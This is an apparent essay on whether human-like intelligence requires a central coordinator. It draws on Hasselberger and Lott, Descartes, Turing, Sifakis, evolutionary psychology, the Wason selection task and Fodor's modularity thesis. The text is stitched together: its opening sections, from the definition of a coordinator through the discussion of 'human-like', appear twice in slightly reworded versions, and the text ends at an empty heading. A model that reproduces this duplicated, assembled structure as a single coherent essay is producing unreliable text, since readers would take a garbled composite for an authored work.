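# Does human-like intelligence require a central coordinator?

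## What does it mean to say that intelligence needs a central coordinator?

A central coordinator is a distinct part of a mind or machine that coordinates the other parts. It determines which of them acts at a given moment, what they pass to one another, and which goals take priority when there isn't time for all of them. Generals and managers play this role in armies and companies. Philosophers have long argued about whether minds have a central coordinator too, psychologists have looked for one in the brain, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have had to decide whether to include one.

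The thesis that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator conflates two claims. The first is that something must do the coordinating, and the second is that a separate part, in charge of the rest, must do it. Four friends cooking a meal in one kitchen have to coordinate, for example over who uses the big pan, but they can do so without appointing a chef.

### Dinner by seven

Suppose a parent has promised dinner by seven. At twenty past six, the sauce is on the stove, a child is lying on the sofa with a fever, and the parent's employer calls. The parent has two perfect devices. One turns any recipe into a series of timed steps, and the other takes a list of symptoms and returns the right illness and treatment. Even together, the devices do not settle what the parent should do next, because one outputs "stir", the other outputs "give fluids", and neither output bears on whether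 to answer the phone.

*Coordination* means the three remaining jobs together. *Selection* is choosing which skill to use now, such as cooking, nursing or talking to the boss. *Combination* is using what is learned through one skill to guide another. A parent who finds while nursing that the child's throat is too sore for solid food can turn the sauce into soup, and also has a reason to ask the employer for the next morning off. *Arbitration* is deciding between goals that compete for the same time or means, as when ten minutes on the phone would take time from cooking or from caring for the child. Selection can occur without arbitration, since a parent with nothing to do but cook still has to choose between chopping and stirring.

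*Where lies the grail?* (Hasselberger and Lott, 2023), a philosophical essay on what "human-level" intelligence amounts to, describes a more extreme kitchen scene. A man keeps making an excellent omelette while the fire alarm sounds and his house burns down. Hasselberger and Lott say he is good at "efficient task-completion" but lacks "intelligent engagement in activity", which is the ability to decide when, where, how and why to do a thing, given everything else one might be doing. They add that a person's situation includes projects that continue in the background. The parent at the stove is also raising a child and earning a living, which is why the phone call matters.

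Hasselberger and Lott's account also requires the ability to make vague goals concrete, which the three jobs leave out. Many human goals, such as hosting a good party or being a good father, are vague until somebody decides what they involve. The parent may end the clash by deciding that toast counts as dinner tonight. This changes the goal itself instead of putting one goal ahead of another, so a system that only arbitrated between fixed goals would never find this solution, even if it arbitrated flawlessly.

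### Machines that did one thing

Much of the support for the thesis comes from the history of machines that were very good at a single task. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without reaching that core. Hasselberger and Lott point out that Kasparov could still make a sandwich, write a book, form a family and speak out against authoritarianism in Russia. According to *Closer to AGI?*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the victory was easy to dismiss at the time because AI systems were good at only one thing.

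François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) diagnoses the mistake well. People play chess using general abilities that they can also apply to much else. A program can instead find strong moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions, which has little to do with how people think. This shortcut offers no clear path to the general abilities. What the engineers learned and built carried over only to similar board games.

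Early text summarisers suggested the same conclusion with simpler methods. Also in 1958, and in the same IBM journal as Newell, Shaw and Simon, Hans Peter Luhn described a program that made abstracts of articles by counting words. It skipped very common words, found the remaining words that the article repeated most, scored each sentence by how densely those words clustered in it, and printed the highest-scoring sentences. It was faster than a human abstractor but hardly better. It could produce an abstract of a paper on childhood fevers, but it had no means of using that information when a child had a fever.

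These historical examples are somewhat less persuasive now, because a single AI system of 2026 can write, program and play games. The question for such systems is how well they manage several goals at once, and the example of Deep Blue doesn't help answer it.

### The argument, step by step

No source seems to state the whole argument explicitly, though Hasselberger and Lott come closest. The version below combines several writers' points.

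1. A machine built for one task can surpass people at that task.
2. Human intelligence consists in bringing many skills to bear on many goals.
3. A collection of skills does not do this by itself.
4. So something must coordinate the skills.
5. So a machine without that something is not intelligent as people are.

Deep Blue is enough to support step 1. For step 2, a good source is *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis 2023), which sorts systems by how many domains they operate in and how many goals they pursue. In Sifakis's view, most AI in 2023 had one domain and one goal, autonomous agents such as self-driving cars handle a fixed set of goals, and people handle sets of goals that keep changing. He lists goal management as one of the five functions of any autonomous agent, along with perception, reflection, planning and knowledge management. He thinks people manage their goals by weighing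 each action on several scales of value at once. Someone tempted to falsify a tax return, for example, has to weigh an economic gain against the legal consequences, and so needs some way to convert one scale into the other. Sifakis admits that nobody understands well how people do this, so step 2 rests almost entirely on a description of what they do.

The argument depends most on step 3. Hasselberger and Lott quote two earlier versions of it. Ben Lorica and Mike Loukides wrote in 2016 that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence", because generality lies in the integration of abilities, not in their number. Murray Shanahan objected in a 2015 book that a "multi-specialist" gets stuck on the first problem outside all its specialities. Only the first objection is about coordination. Shanahan's machine lacks a skill, and an ability to learn or invent new skills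 would fix that, but the machine might still have no way to choose between stove, sofa and telephone.

Hasselberger and Lott's own reason for step 3 is that a machine with many narrow skills must also judge when a skill is called for, which one to use, which others to combine it with, and in what order. Even giving directions to a passer-by takes this judgement. They deny that it is one more skill of the same order as chess. But it might be, since an engineer could add a module (a part specialised for one kind of problem) that chooses among the other modules. The enlarged collection would then coordinate itself, and step 3 would be false of it. A defender can fairly answer that the new module is exactly what step 4 calls for, but this reduces step 3 to little more than the claim that a collection without coordination lacks coordination. To have more content, the step needs a reason why choosing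 differs from other skills. Hasselberger and Lott argue that chess has a precise condition of success, while "what matters now?" ranges over an indefinite number of tasks and projects. This shows that the choosing module would need an enormous scope, but not that no module could have it.

The words "as people are" in step 5 also matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reports the objection that the higher abilities of machines are "episodic, detached, and disintegral", and the reply that piecemeal intelligence is still intelligence, as in simpler animals and savants. That reply seems right. An uncoordinated machine may be intelligent in its own way, and step 5 can show at most that its intelligence is not human-like.

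The argument does not show that a central coordinator is necessary, because the "something" in step 4 could be a separate part or a way in which the skills affect one another. The thesis also requires that only a separate part in charge of the others can coordinate them, and none of these writers argues for that. Hasselberger and Lott expressly leave open what mechanism or architecture would do the integrating.

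### Descartes's universal instrument

In part V of *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes gives a version of the argument that people still cite. He treats the human body as a machine. He thinks nobody could tell a mechanical ape from a real one, but he proposes two tests for telling a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. First, the machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and without knowledge.

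Descartes bases the second test on the claim that reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", while the organs of a machine need a particular arrangement for each particular action. Because the occasions in life vary so much, he considers it "morally impossible" for any machine to contain enough arrangements to act in all of them as reason enables people to act. "Morally impossible" meant impossible for all practical purposes, which is weaker than a contradiction. His argument therefore requires only that there be more occasions than the arrangements anyone could fit into a body, not that there be infinitely many. To use an example that is not his, suppose the right thing to do this evening depends on forty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the child is feverish and whether the sauce is catching. There are then 2<sup>40</sup> possible evenings, more than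 a trillion, and the machine would need a separate arrangement for each.

Descartes also observed that some animals outdo people in certain actions but show no skill at all in others, and he took this unevenness as proof that they have no reason. He gave the example of a clock, which is made of wheels and weights but measures time better than we can. By that standard, Deep Blue's victory was evidence only that its parts were very well arranged for chess.

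The *Discourse* gives less support to a central coordinator than one might expect. Descartes describes reason as one instrument that serves for everything, not as a manager of specialists. He also gives the mechanical body a kind of centre, with a "common sense" that receives impressions from the various senses, a memory that keeps them, and a "fantasy" that recombines them and moves the limbs accordingly. He held that all of this could run without a soul, and he thought that animals have no reason at all, although their organs are like ours. He therefore did not think that a central meeting place was enough for reason.

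His weakest premise is that every action needs its own arrangement. In 1936–7 Alan Turing described a machine that reads the instructions for any other computing machine and carries them out. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one fixed mechanism can therefore do whatever any digital computer can do, apart from differences in speed. A similar reply applies to the first test, since a finite set of rules that can be reapplied to their own results can generate an unlimited number of sentences. A trillion evenings also don't require a trillion mechanisms if a modest set of rules can take the forty facts as input.

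Turing's result doesn't solve the parent's problem. A universal computer that stores a perfect recipe program and a perfect diagnostic program still has to run one of them at twenty past six. Accepting Turing's answer to Descartes's worry about fitting enough arrangements into one body still leaves the question of how to choose among the programs the machine already has.

### What "requires" could mean

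People who hold that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator could mean at least three things by "requires", and different evidence bears on each.

People who say that intelligence needs a central coordinator could mean that a coordinator is part of the meaning of intelligence, as three sides are part of the meaning of "triangle". No experiment could test this, so the evidence is how people use the word and which definitions are useful. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter take the opposite view. They treat intelligence as the effect of various capacities, and allow that capacities humans lack might have the same effect. If a household robot brought every such evening to a good end, and engineers opened it up and found no part in charge, few people would stop calling it intelligent. They would hesitate far more to call the man with the omelette intelligent, because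 his failure lies in what he does and not in how his mind is built. So there is a decent case that coordination is part of what we mean by human-like intelligence, but very little case that a separate coordinating part is.

On a second reading, such intelligence can't be built without a coordinator. This is a claim about all possible designs, so one counterexample would disprove it: a system with no part in charge that handled the parent's evenings as well as parents do. The claim is harder to support. A proof would have to rule out every arrangement in which the parts coordinate among themselves. Proving that uncoordinated parts must fail would not be enough, since everyone agrees that coordination is needed. A long record of failed attempts to build a system without a coordinator would be some evidence, but it might only reflect the limits of the engineers. A successful system with a coordinator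 would show that one design works, but it would not test the others.

The claim could instead be about how human intelligence happens to work. The evidence would then come from brain injuries, brain scans and the mistakes people make when they do several tasks at once. Finding a central coordinator in people would show engineers that this is one workable design, though not that it is the only one. If people turned out not to have one, that would disprove the claim that human-like intelligence requires it.

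### What "human-like" could mean

A machine can be like a person in what it does or in how it is organised. Hasselberger and Lott call a machine "human-level" if it performs the same intelligent activities as people, and "human-like" if it also relies on similar underlying processes. For example, a neural network may recognise faces as well as people do but by quite different means. Their argument is only about performance.

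Sifakis gives sameness of performance an exact form, which he calls the replacement test. Take two systems, S₁ and S₂, in the same setting. Let t be any test case, let S(t) be what a system does in response, and let P(t, S(t)) be true when the response is a success. Then S₁ can replace S₂ at the task if, for every t,

P(t, S₂(t)) ⇒ P(t, S₁(t)).

In words, S₁ succeeds wherever S₂ does. Whether one system can replace another depends on what counts as a test case. The recipe-reader can replace the parent if the cases are recipes, and the diagnostician can if they are lists of symptoms. But if the cases are whole evenings, including phone calls, the two devices together cannot replace the parent, because success then depends on how to divide forty minutes, and neither device outputs that. The best sense I can give to step 3 of the argument is that being replaceable at each task does not add up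 to being replaceable at all of them together.

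## What does it mean to say that intelligence needs a central coordinator?

A central coordinator is a distinct part of a mind or machine that determines which other parts act at a given moment, what they pass to one another, and which goals take priority when there isn't time for all of them. Generals play this role in armies, and managers play it in companies. Philosophers have long argued over whether minds have a central coordinator, psychologists have looked for one in the brain, and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have had to decide whether to include one.

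The thesis that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator combines the claim that coordination is necessary with the claim that a separate part, in charge of the rest, must do it. The first claim can be true without the second. Four friends cooking a meal in one kitchen, for example, have to sort out who gets the big pan, but they can do this without appointing a chef.

### Dinner by seven

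Suppose a parent has promised dinner by seven. At twenty past six, the sauce is on the stove, a child is lying on the sofa with a fever, and the parent's employer calls. The parent has two perfect devices. The recipe-reader turns any recipe into a series of timed steps, and the diagnostician takes a list of symptoms and returns the right illness and treatment. Each does its job better than any parent could, but the two together do not settle what to do next. The recipe-reader outputs "stir" and the diagnostician outputs "give fluids", but neither output helps the parent decide whether to answer the phone.

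*Coordination* means selection, combination and arbitration taken together. A parent who is making dinner, nursing a sick child and talking to the boss on the phone may need all three. *Selection* is choosing which skill to use now, such as cooking or nursing. *Combination* is using information from one skill to guide another. If the child's throat is too sore for solid food, the parent can turn the sauce into soup and ask the boss for tomorrow morning off. *Arbitration* is deciding between goals that compete for the same time or means, as when ten minutes on the phone would take time from the sauce or the child. Selection can occur without arbitration, since a parent with nothing to do but cook still has to choose between chopping and stirring.

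*Where lies the grail?* (Hasselberger and Lott, 2023), a philosophical essay on "human-level" intelligence, describes a harsher kitchen scene, in which a man goes on making an omelette while the fire alarm sounds and his house burns down. Hasselberger and Lott say he is good at "efficient task-completion" but lacks "intelligent engagement in activity", the ability to decide when, where, how and why to do something, given everything else one might be doing. They add that a person's situation includes projects that continue in the background. The phone call matters because the parent at the stove is also raising a child and earning a living.

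Their account also requires the ability to decide what a goal means, which the three jobs leave out. Many human goals are vague until somebody makes them concrete; two of their examples are hosting a good party and being a good father. The parent may end the clash by deciding that toast counts as dinner tonight. This changes the goal itself, so neither goal has to lose to the other. A system that treated its goals as fixed would never find this solution, even if it arbitrated between them flawlessly.

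### Machines that did one thing

The thesis is persuasive largely because of the history of machines that were good at a single task. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI research, wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without having reached that core. Hasselberger and Lott point out that Kasparov could still make a sandwich, write a book, form a family and speak out against authoritarianism in Russia. According to *Closer to AGI?*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the victory was easy to dismiss because AI systems were good at only one thing.

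François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains the mistake well. People play chess using general abilities that they can also apply to much else. A program can take a shortcut to strong moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches, which has little to do with how people think. There is no clear way to get from this shortcut to the general abilities. What engineers learned and built for chess carried over only to similar board games.

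Early text summarisers suggest the same lesson in a simpler way. Also in 1958, in the same IBM journal as Newell, Shaw and Simon, Hans Peter Luhn described a program that made abstracts of articles by counting words. It skipped very common words, found which of the remaining words the article repeated most, scored each sentence by how densely those words clustered in it, and printed the highest-scoring sentences. The program was fast, but its abstracts were not very good. It also had no way to use the information in them, so it could produce an abstract of a paper on childhood fevers but could not apply any of it to a child with a fever.

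These examples are less persuasive than they once were, because a single AI system of 2026 can write, program and play games. The open question about such systems is how well they manage several goals at once, and Deep Blue, which only played chess, doesn't help answer it.

### The argument, step by step

No single source seems to state the whole argument explicitly, though Hasselberger and Lott come closest. The following version combines points from several writers.

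1. A single-task machine can surpass people at its task.
2. Human intelligence consists in bringing many skills to bear on many goals.
3. A collection of skills does not do this by itself.
4. So something must coordinate the skills.
5. So a machine without that something is not intelligent as people are.

Deep Blue is enough to support step 1. Support for step 2 comes from the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis. In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), he classifies systems by how many domains they operate in and how many goals they pursue. In his view, most AI at the time had one domain and one goal, while autonomous agents handle fixed sets of goals and people handle sets of goals that keep changing. He counts goal management among the five functions of an autonomous agent, along with perception, reflection, planning and knowledge management. He thinks people manage their goals by weighing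 each action on several scales of value at once. For example, someone tempted to falsify a tax return has to weigh the economic gain against the legal consequences, and so needs some way to convert one into the other. Sifakis admits that this mechanism is poorly understood, so step 2 rests on a description of what people do and on very little about how they do it.

The argument depends most on step 3. Hasselberger and Lott quote two earlier versions of it. Ben Lorica and Mike Loukides wrote in 2016 that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence", because generality depends on how abilities are integrated rather than how many there are. Murray Shanahan objected in a 2015 book that a "multi-specialist" gets stuck when it meets a problem outside its specialities. Only the first objection is about coordination. Shanahan's machine lacks a skill, and it would need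 the ability to learn or invent new ones. Even with that ability, it might still have no way to choose between stove, sofa and telephone.

Hasselberger and Lott's own reason for step 3 is that a machine with many narrow skills must also judge whether a skill is needed, which one, which others to combine it with, and in what order. Even giving directions to a passer-by takes this judgement, and they deny that it is just another skill like chess. But an engineer could add a module (a part specialised for one kind of problem) that specialises in choosing among the other modules. The enlarged collection would then coordinate itself, and step 3 would be false of it. A defender can answer that the new module is what step 4 requires. That is fair, but step 3 then amounts to little more than the claim that a collection without coordination lacks coordination. To have more content, it needs a reason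 why choosing differs from other skills. Hasselberger and Lott offer one, which is that chess has a precise condition of success, while the question of what matters now ranges over an indefinite number of tasks and projects. This shows that the choosing module would need an enormous scope, but not that such a module is impossible.

The words "as people are" also limit step 5 to human-like intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the objection that the higher abilities of machines are "episodic, detached, and disintegral" and the reply that piecemeal intelligence is still intelligence, as it is in simpler animals and in savants. The reply seems right. An uncoordinated machine may be intelligent in its own way, so step 5 can at most rule out its being intelligent in the way people are.

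The argument also does not show that intelligence needs a central coordinator. The "something" in step 4 could be a separate part or a way in which the skills affect one another. The thesis requires the further premise that only a separate part in charge of the others can coordinate them. Hasselberger and Lott do not argue for that premise, and they expressly leave open what mechanism or architecture would do the integrating.

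### Descartes's universal instrument

Descartes gave an early version of the argument in *Discourse on the method* (1637). In part V he treats the human body as a machine and asks how anyone could tell a machine that looked and moved like a person from a real person. He thinks nobody could tell a mechanical ape from a real ape, but he proposes two tests for a mechanical person. First, although it might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain place, it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, although it might do many things as well as we do, or better, it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and without knowledge.

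Descartes bases the second test on a difference between reason and machines. Reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. Because the occasions of life vary so much, he thinks it "morally impossible" for any machine to contain enough arrangements to act in all of them as reason enables people to act. "Morally impossible" meant impossible for all practical purposes, which is weaker than a contradiction. His argument therefore requires only that there be more occasions than anyone could fit arrangements for into a body, not that there be infinitely many. To take an example that is not his, suppose the right thing to do this evening depends on forty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the child is feverish or the sauce is burning. There are then 2⁴⁰ possible evenings, and a machine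 that needed a separate arrangement for each would need more than a trillion arrangements.

Descartes also observed that some animals outdo people in certain actions but show no skill at all in others, and he took this unevenness as a sign that they have no reason. A clock made of wheels and weights, he remarks, measures time better than we can. By that standard, Deep Blue's victory was evidence only that its parts were very well arranged for chess.

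The *Discourse* gives less support to the idea of a central coordinator than one might expect. Descartes describes reason as one instrument that serves for everything, rather than as a manager of specialists. He had also already given the mechanical body a kind of centre, with a "common sense" that receives impressions from the various senses, a memory that keeps them, and a "fantasy" that recombines them and moves the limbs accordingly. He held that all of this could run without the guidance of the will. He also thought that animals have no reason at all, even though they have many organs like ours, so he did not consider a central meeting place for the senses enough to produce reason.

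His weakest premise is that every action needs its own arrangement. In 1936–7 Alan Turing described a machine that reads the instructions for any other computing machine and carries them out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one fixed mechanism can therefore do whatever any digital computer can do, speed aside. A similar reply applies to the first test, because a finite set of rules can generate endless sentences when the rules apply again to their own results. A trillion evenings also don't require a trillion mechanisms if a modest set of rules can take the forty facts as input.

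Turing's result doesn't solve the parent's problem, though. A universal computer that stores a perfect recipe program and a perfect diagnostic program still has to select which one to run at twenty past six. If we accept Turing's answer to Descartes's worry about fitting enough arrangements into one body, we still have to explain how to choose among the programs the machine already has.

### What "requires" could mean

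People who hold that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator could mean at least three things by "requires", and different evidence bears on each.

The claim could mean that a coordinator is part of the definition of intelligence, as three sides are part of the definition of a triangle. No experiment could test this, so the evidence has to come from how people use the word and which definitions are useful. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) counts against this reading, because it treats intelligence as the effect of various capacities and allows that others, including some that humans may lack, could also produce it. If engineers opened up a household robot that handled all such evenings well and found no part in charge, few people would stop calling it intelligent. They would be much more hesitant to call the man with the omelette intelligent, because his failure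 is in what he does, however his mind is organized. So coordination is plausibly part of what we mean by human-like intelligence, but there is little reason to include a separate part that does the coordinating.

On a stronger reading, human-like intelligence cannot be built without a central coordinator. This claim covers all possible designs, so one counterexample would refute it, such as a system with no part in charge that handled the parent's evenings as well as parents do. The claim is harder to support. A proof that uncoordinated parts must fail would not be enough, because parts might coordinate among themselves, and the proof would have to rule out every such arrangement. A long record of failed attempts to build a system without a central coordinator would be some evidence, but it might only reflect the limits of the engineers. A successful system with a central coordinator would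 show that one design works without testing the others.

The claim could also be about how human intelligence happens to work. The evidence would then come from brain injuries, brain scans and the mistakes people make when they do several tasks at once. If people do have a central coordinator, engineers learn that this design can work, but not that it is the only one that can. Human-like intelligence would be possible without a central coordinator if people turn out not to have one.

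### What "human-like" could mean

A machine can resemble a person in its performance or in its organisation. Hasselberger and Lott call a machine "human-level" if it performs the same intelligent activities as a person, and "human-like" if it also relies on similar underlying processes. A neural network, for example, may classify faces by means quite unlike ours. Hasselberger and Lott's argument concerns only performance.

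Sifakis gives sameness of performance an exact form, which he calls the replacement test. Take two systems, S₁ and S₂, in the same setting. Let t be any test case, let S(t) be what a system does in response, and let P(t, S(t)) be true when the response is a success. Then S₁ can replace S₂ at the task if, for every t,

P(t, S₂(t)) ⇒ P(t, S₁(t)).

In words, S₁ succeeds wherever S₂ does. Whether a machine can replace a person in this sense depends on what counts as a test case. The recipe-reader can replace the parent if the cases are recipes, and the diagnostician can if they are lists of symptoms. If the cases are whole evenings, phone calls included, the two devices together cannot replace the parent, because success then depends on how to divide forty minutes, and neither device outputs that. This is a more precise version of step 3 of the argument, that a machine that can replace a person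 at each task separately may still fail to replace the person at all of them together. Sifakis warns that criteria of success are often hard to state exactly, and those for "a good evening" surely are.

If "human-like" means organised the way people are, the thesis is trivially true if people have a central coordinator and false if they don't, which is a question for brain science. If it means matching human performance, the thesis is that no machine could do so without a central coordinator. This second version is the one that would be useful to engineers, but it also has the least direct evidence.

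### A part in charge, or none

A household robot in the parent's place might have one module for cooking, one for nursing and one for the telephone. An engineer could add a central coordinator, a scheduler that receives reports from the three modules, holds a list of how much dinner, the child and the job matter, and sends back orders. Or the engineer could leave out the scheduler and let the modules bid for the robot's arms, each raising its bid as its task becomes more urgent, with the arms going to the highest bidder. This is *distributed coordination*, which results from interactions among the parts, with no part in charge. Either design can do the job badly. A scheduler whose list gives the child too little weight will leave the child waiting, and in an auction the telephone module can outbid the nursing module when the child is feverish but quiet.

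Researchers have proposed machines with and without a central coordinator. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes an architecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which a "configurator" coordinates the modules and sets the order of work. It also describes the global workspace, a limited store that specialised parts compete to fill. The store's contents go out to all of these parts, and no central coordinator delegates tasks.

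The line between a central coordinator and an auction is not perfectly sharp, because something in the auction has to compare the bids, and a defender of the thesis could call that comparison a tiny coordinator. But a circuit can compare bids by passing on the strongest signal, without holding a list of goals or giving orders. Most of the work is in setting the bids, which the cooking, nursing and telephone modules do themselves.

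Both robots might serve dinner at seven, so watching them will not tell them apart. An investigator could instead disable one part at a time. Without its scheduler, the first robot can still cook and nurse but can no longer choose between them. The second robot has no part that specializes in choosing. This test can mislead, because cutting the wires that carry the bids would also ruin the second robot's ability to choose, even though the wires are not in charge of anything. Adjusting a part is safer than removing it. If the investigator raises the weight of answering the phone on the scheduler's list, the first robot picks up sooner while each of its modules works exactly as before. The second robot has no such list, so the investigator can get the same change only by altering how the modules bid.

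## Is the human mind a Swiss army knife of separate tools?

One influential theory of the human mind seems to leave no room for a central coordinator. Evolutionary psychology explains features of the mind by the problems our ancestors had to solve. In the early 1990s two of its founders, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, which can do many jobs because it has many tools, each good at one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* cites the psychologist Steven Pinker for the same comparison. If people have minds like this, either they are a counterexample to the thesis that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator, or the comparison leaves something out.

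### A tool for each problem

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, expect the brain to have specialized circuits, and they argue for this from engineering. People own both screwdrivers and saws because each does its own job better than the other could. Likewise, the heart pumps blood and the liver breaks down poisons, and neither could do the other's job. In their view, natural selection shapes circuits to solve problems that recurred in a species' history and affected how many offspring its members had, such as finding food and choosing a mate. They remark that a woman who chose a mate by her standards for food might end up with a huge chocolate bar, because these problems differ in what counts as success.

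They also argue that a system that knows little in advance has to consider more options at each step, and that the possible sequences multiply very quickly. Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, call this combinatorial explosion. Suppose a robot in the parent's kitchen has twenty possible actions at each step and plans five steps ahead. It faces 20⁵ sequences, or 3.2 million. A cooking tool that considers only three sensible actions at each step faces 3⁵, or 243. Built-in assumptions can narrow the options in this way. Infants of two and a half months already expect solid objects not to pass through one another, so as they learn about the world, they don't have to consider that a toy train might glide through a block of wood.

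Cosmides and Tooby conclude that all-purpose methods are weak everywhere, and that a mind becomes more capable as it gains more special-purpose ones. I think their argument shows instead that a general method needs some way to ignore most possibilities. Evolved tools can provide this, but so can learning. An experienced cook, for example, considers very few actions at each step because she has learned what to ignore.

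The chocolate bar example also raises a problem for those who proposed it. If each tool has its own standard of success, and these standards can't be converted into one another, then none of them can settle how to divide an evening between the tools. So the more separate the tools are, the more arbitration they need.

Cosmides and Tooby describe the brain as a collection of "dedicated mini-computers", but they add that there must "of course" be circuits that specialise in integrating what the mini-computers produce. In their account of vision, separate circuits detect shape, motion, distance and colour, and higher-level circuits check these results against one another and resolve contradictions. They say much less about how a person chooses between goals than about how the brain combines results like these. However, they do suggest that an emotion coordinates the whole mind, getting its many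 mechanisms to work together in a situation that our ancestors often faced. Fear of a lion, for instance, might put hunger aside and direct attention to the nearest tree. This would settle the choice between eating and fleeing without deliberation, but it wouldn't work for a phone call from an employer or any other situation that wasn't common enough for natural selection to have shaped the response.

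### Catching cheaters

The best-known experiments in support of the Swiss army knife view use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966 to study logical reasoning. Participants see four cards and a rule of the form "if P then Q", and must choose only the cards they need to turn over to check whether any card breaks the rule. In the abstract version, the cards might show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose the vowel and the even number instead.

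Everyday content doesn't help much. In one version the rule is that anyone who goes into Boston takes the subway, and the cards read "Boston", "Arlington", "subway" and "cab". The right choice is "Boston" and "cab". Cosmides and Tooby report that generally fewer than 25% of people choose the right cards for descriptive rules like this one, and that formal training in logic makes little difference.

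Cosmides and Tooby then kept the structure of the puzzle but changed what the rule was about. In one version, a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his chest. Cassava is the benefit, the tattoo is the requirement for it, and a cheater takes the benefit without meeting the requirement. Now 65–80% of people chose the right cards ("ate cassava root" and "no tattoo"), even though the custom was unfamiliar to them. Cosmides and Tooby found the same pattern in several Western countries, in Hong Kong and among the Shiwiar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting and gardening.

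Cosmides and Tooby reversed the rule to test whether people simply reason more logically when the content interests them. Suppose I offer you a deal: "If I give you $100, then give me your watch." I cheat you if I take the watch and don't pay, but the rule is logically broken only if I pay and you keep the watch. A logician would therefore turn over "paid" and "no watch". People looking for a cheater turn over "watch taken" and "didn't pay", which is logically wrong but useful for catching cheats. It is hard to explain that choice as better logical reasoning.

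The main rival explanation is Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak's 1985 proposal that people learn general schemas for permission, of the form "to do this, you must first do that". In one of their experiments, about 60% of participants solved a permission problem with no concrete content, compared with about 20% for the standard card puzzle. Such a schema would apply to cheating as well as driving licences and safety rules, so people would not need a special cheater-detector. Cosmides and Tooby reply that people do worse when a violation would be an innocent mistake rather than deliberate cheating, a difference that should not matter if they were using a permission schema. But people are also good at spotting broken safety rules, and Cosmides and Tooby need a separate mechanism to explain this, whereas Cheng and Holyoak can explain both abilities with one schema.

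Dan Sperber, who defends the modular mind, doubts that the puzzle shows much either way. In 1995 he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto got people to score high on purely descriptive rules by wording the story so that a violation was the obvious thing to look for. If he is right, some of the gap in scores between the Boston and cassava rules comes from how people understand the question.

I think the reversed rule is decent evidence for specialised reasoning about exchanges, and weaker evidence that it evolved by natural selection. For the question of coordination, the design of the experiment matters more than who is right. Participants were given one problem and told what to look for, so they didn't have to notice that someone might be cheating or decide whether catching the cheater was worth the time.

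### Fodor's line between perception and thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that part of the mind consists of special tools, but in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he confined them to perception and language. He also defined modules more strictly than most of his successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine marks of a module in his sense, such as speed and automatic operation. The most important is encapsulation, which means that the module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads pointing in different directions make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system doesn't use your knowledge of their lengths.

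Perception may be less sealed off than Fodor thought. Hearing seems to affect sight, since people who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. The meaning of a sentence also seems to affect the sounds people hear in it. When a cough hides the first sound of a word, as in "the *eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the sentence ends with "orange", they hear "peel".

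Still, the part of Fodor's view that matters most here is his denial that modules could fix beliefs, that is, settle what a person takes to be true. He used two terms to explain why.

Belief fixation is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else. Suppose the parent wonders whether the child has flu. The child's temperature is relevant, but so is a letter from school about measles, and so is the fact that the thermometer fell on the floor last week, even though that fact isn't about illness. Nobody could list in advance which facts to put inside a diagnosis module, because the parent might need anything they know.

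Belief fixation is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. The parent might instead suspect that the child is well and warmed the thermometer on a radiator to get out of a maths test. This explains the reading just as well, but the parent would also have to believe that an honest child is lying, that the flushed cheeks are a coincidence, and that the school is wrong about the date of the test. The flu explanation is better because it leaves the parent with a simpler and less disrupted set of beliefs. That simplicity is a property of the whole set, so a module with access to only part of the set can't measure it.

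Fodor took scientific theorizing as his model, which may exaggerate the problem. Scientists can spend decades looking for relevant facts, while a parent spends a minute and stops after three or four. An ordinary mind may not need to weigh everything it knows, but it does need to find the right three or four facts, and it's not obvious how a set of sealed modules would find them.

Fodor's "central systems" combine information from different sources. But he didn't show that they are a central coordinator in the sense of a part in charge, one that gives orders to the modules or ranks a person's goals, and he thought cognitive science had hardly begun to understand how they work.

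### Who hands out the problems?

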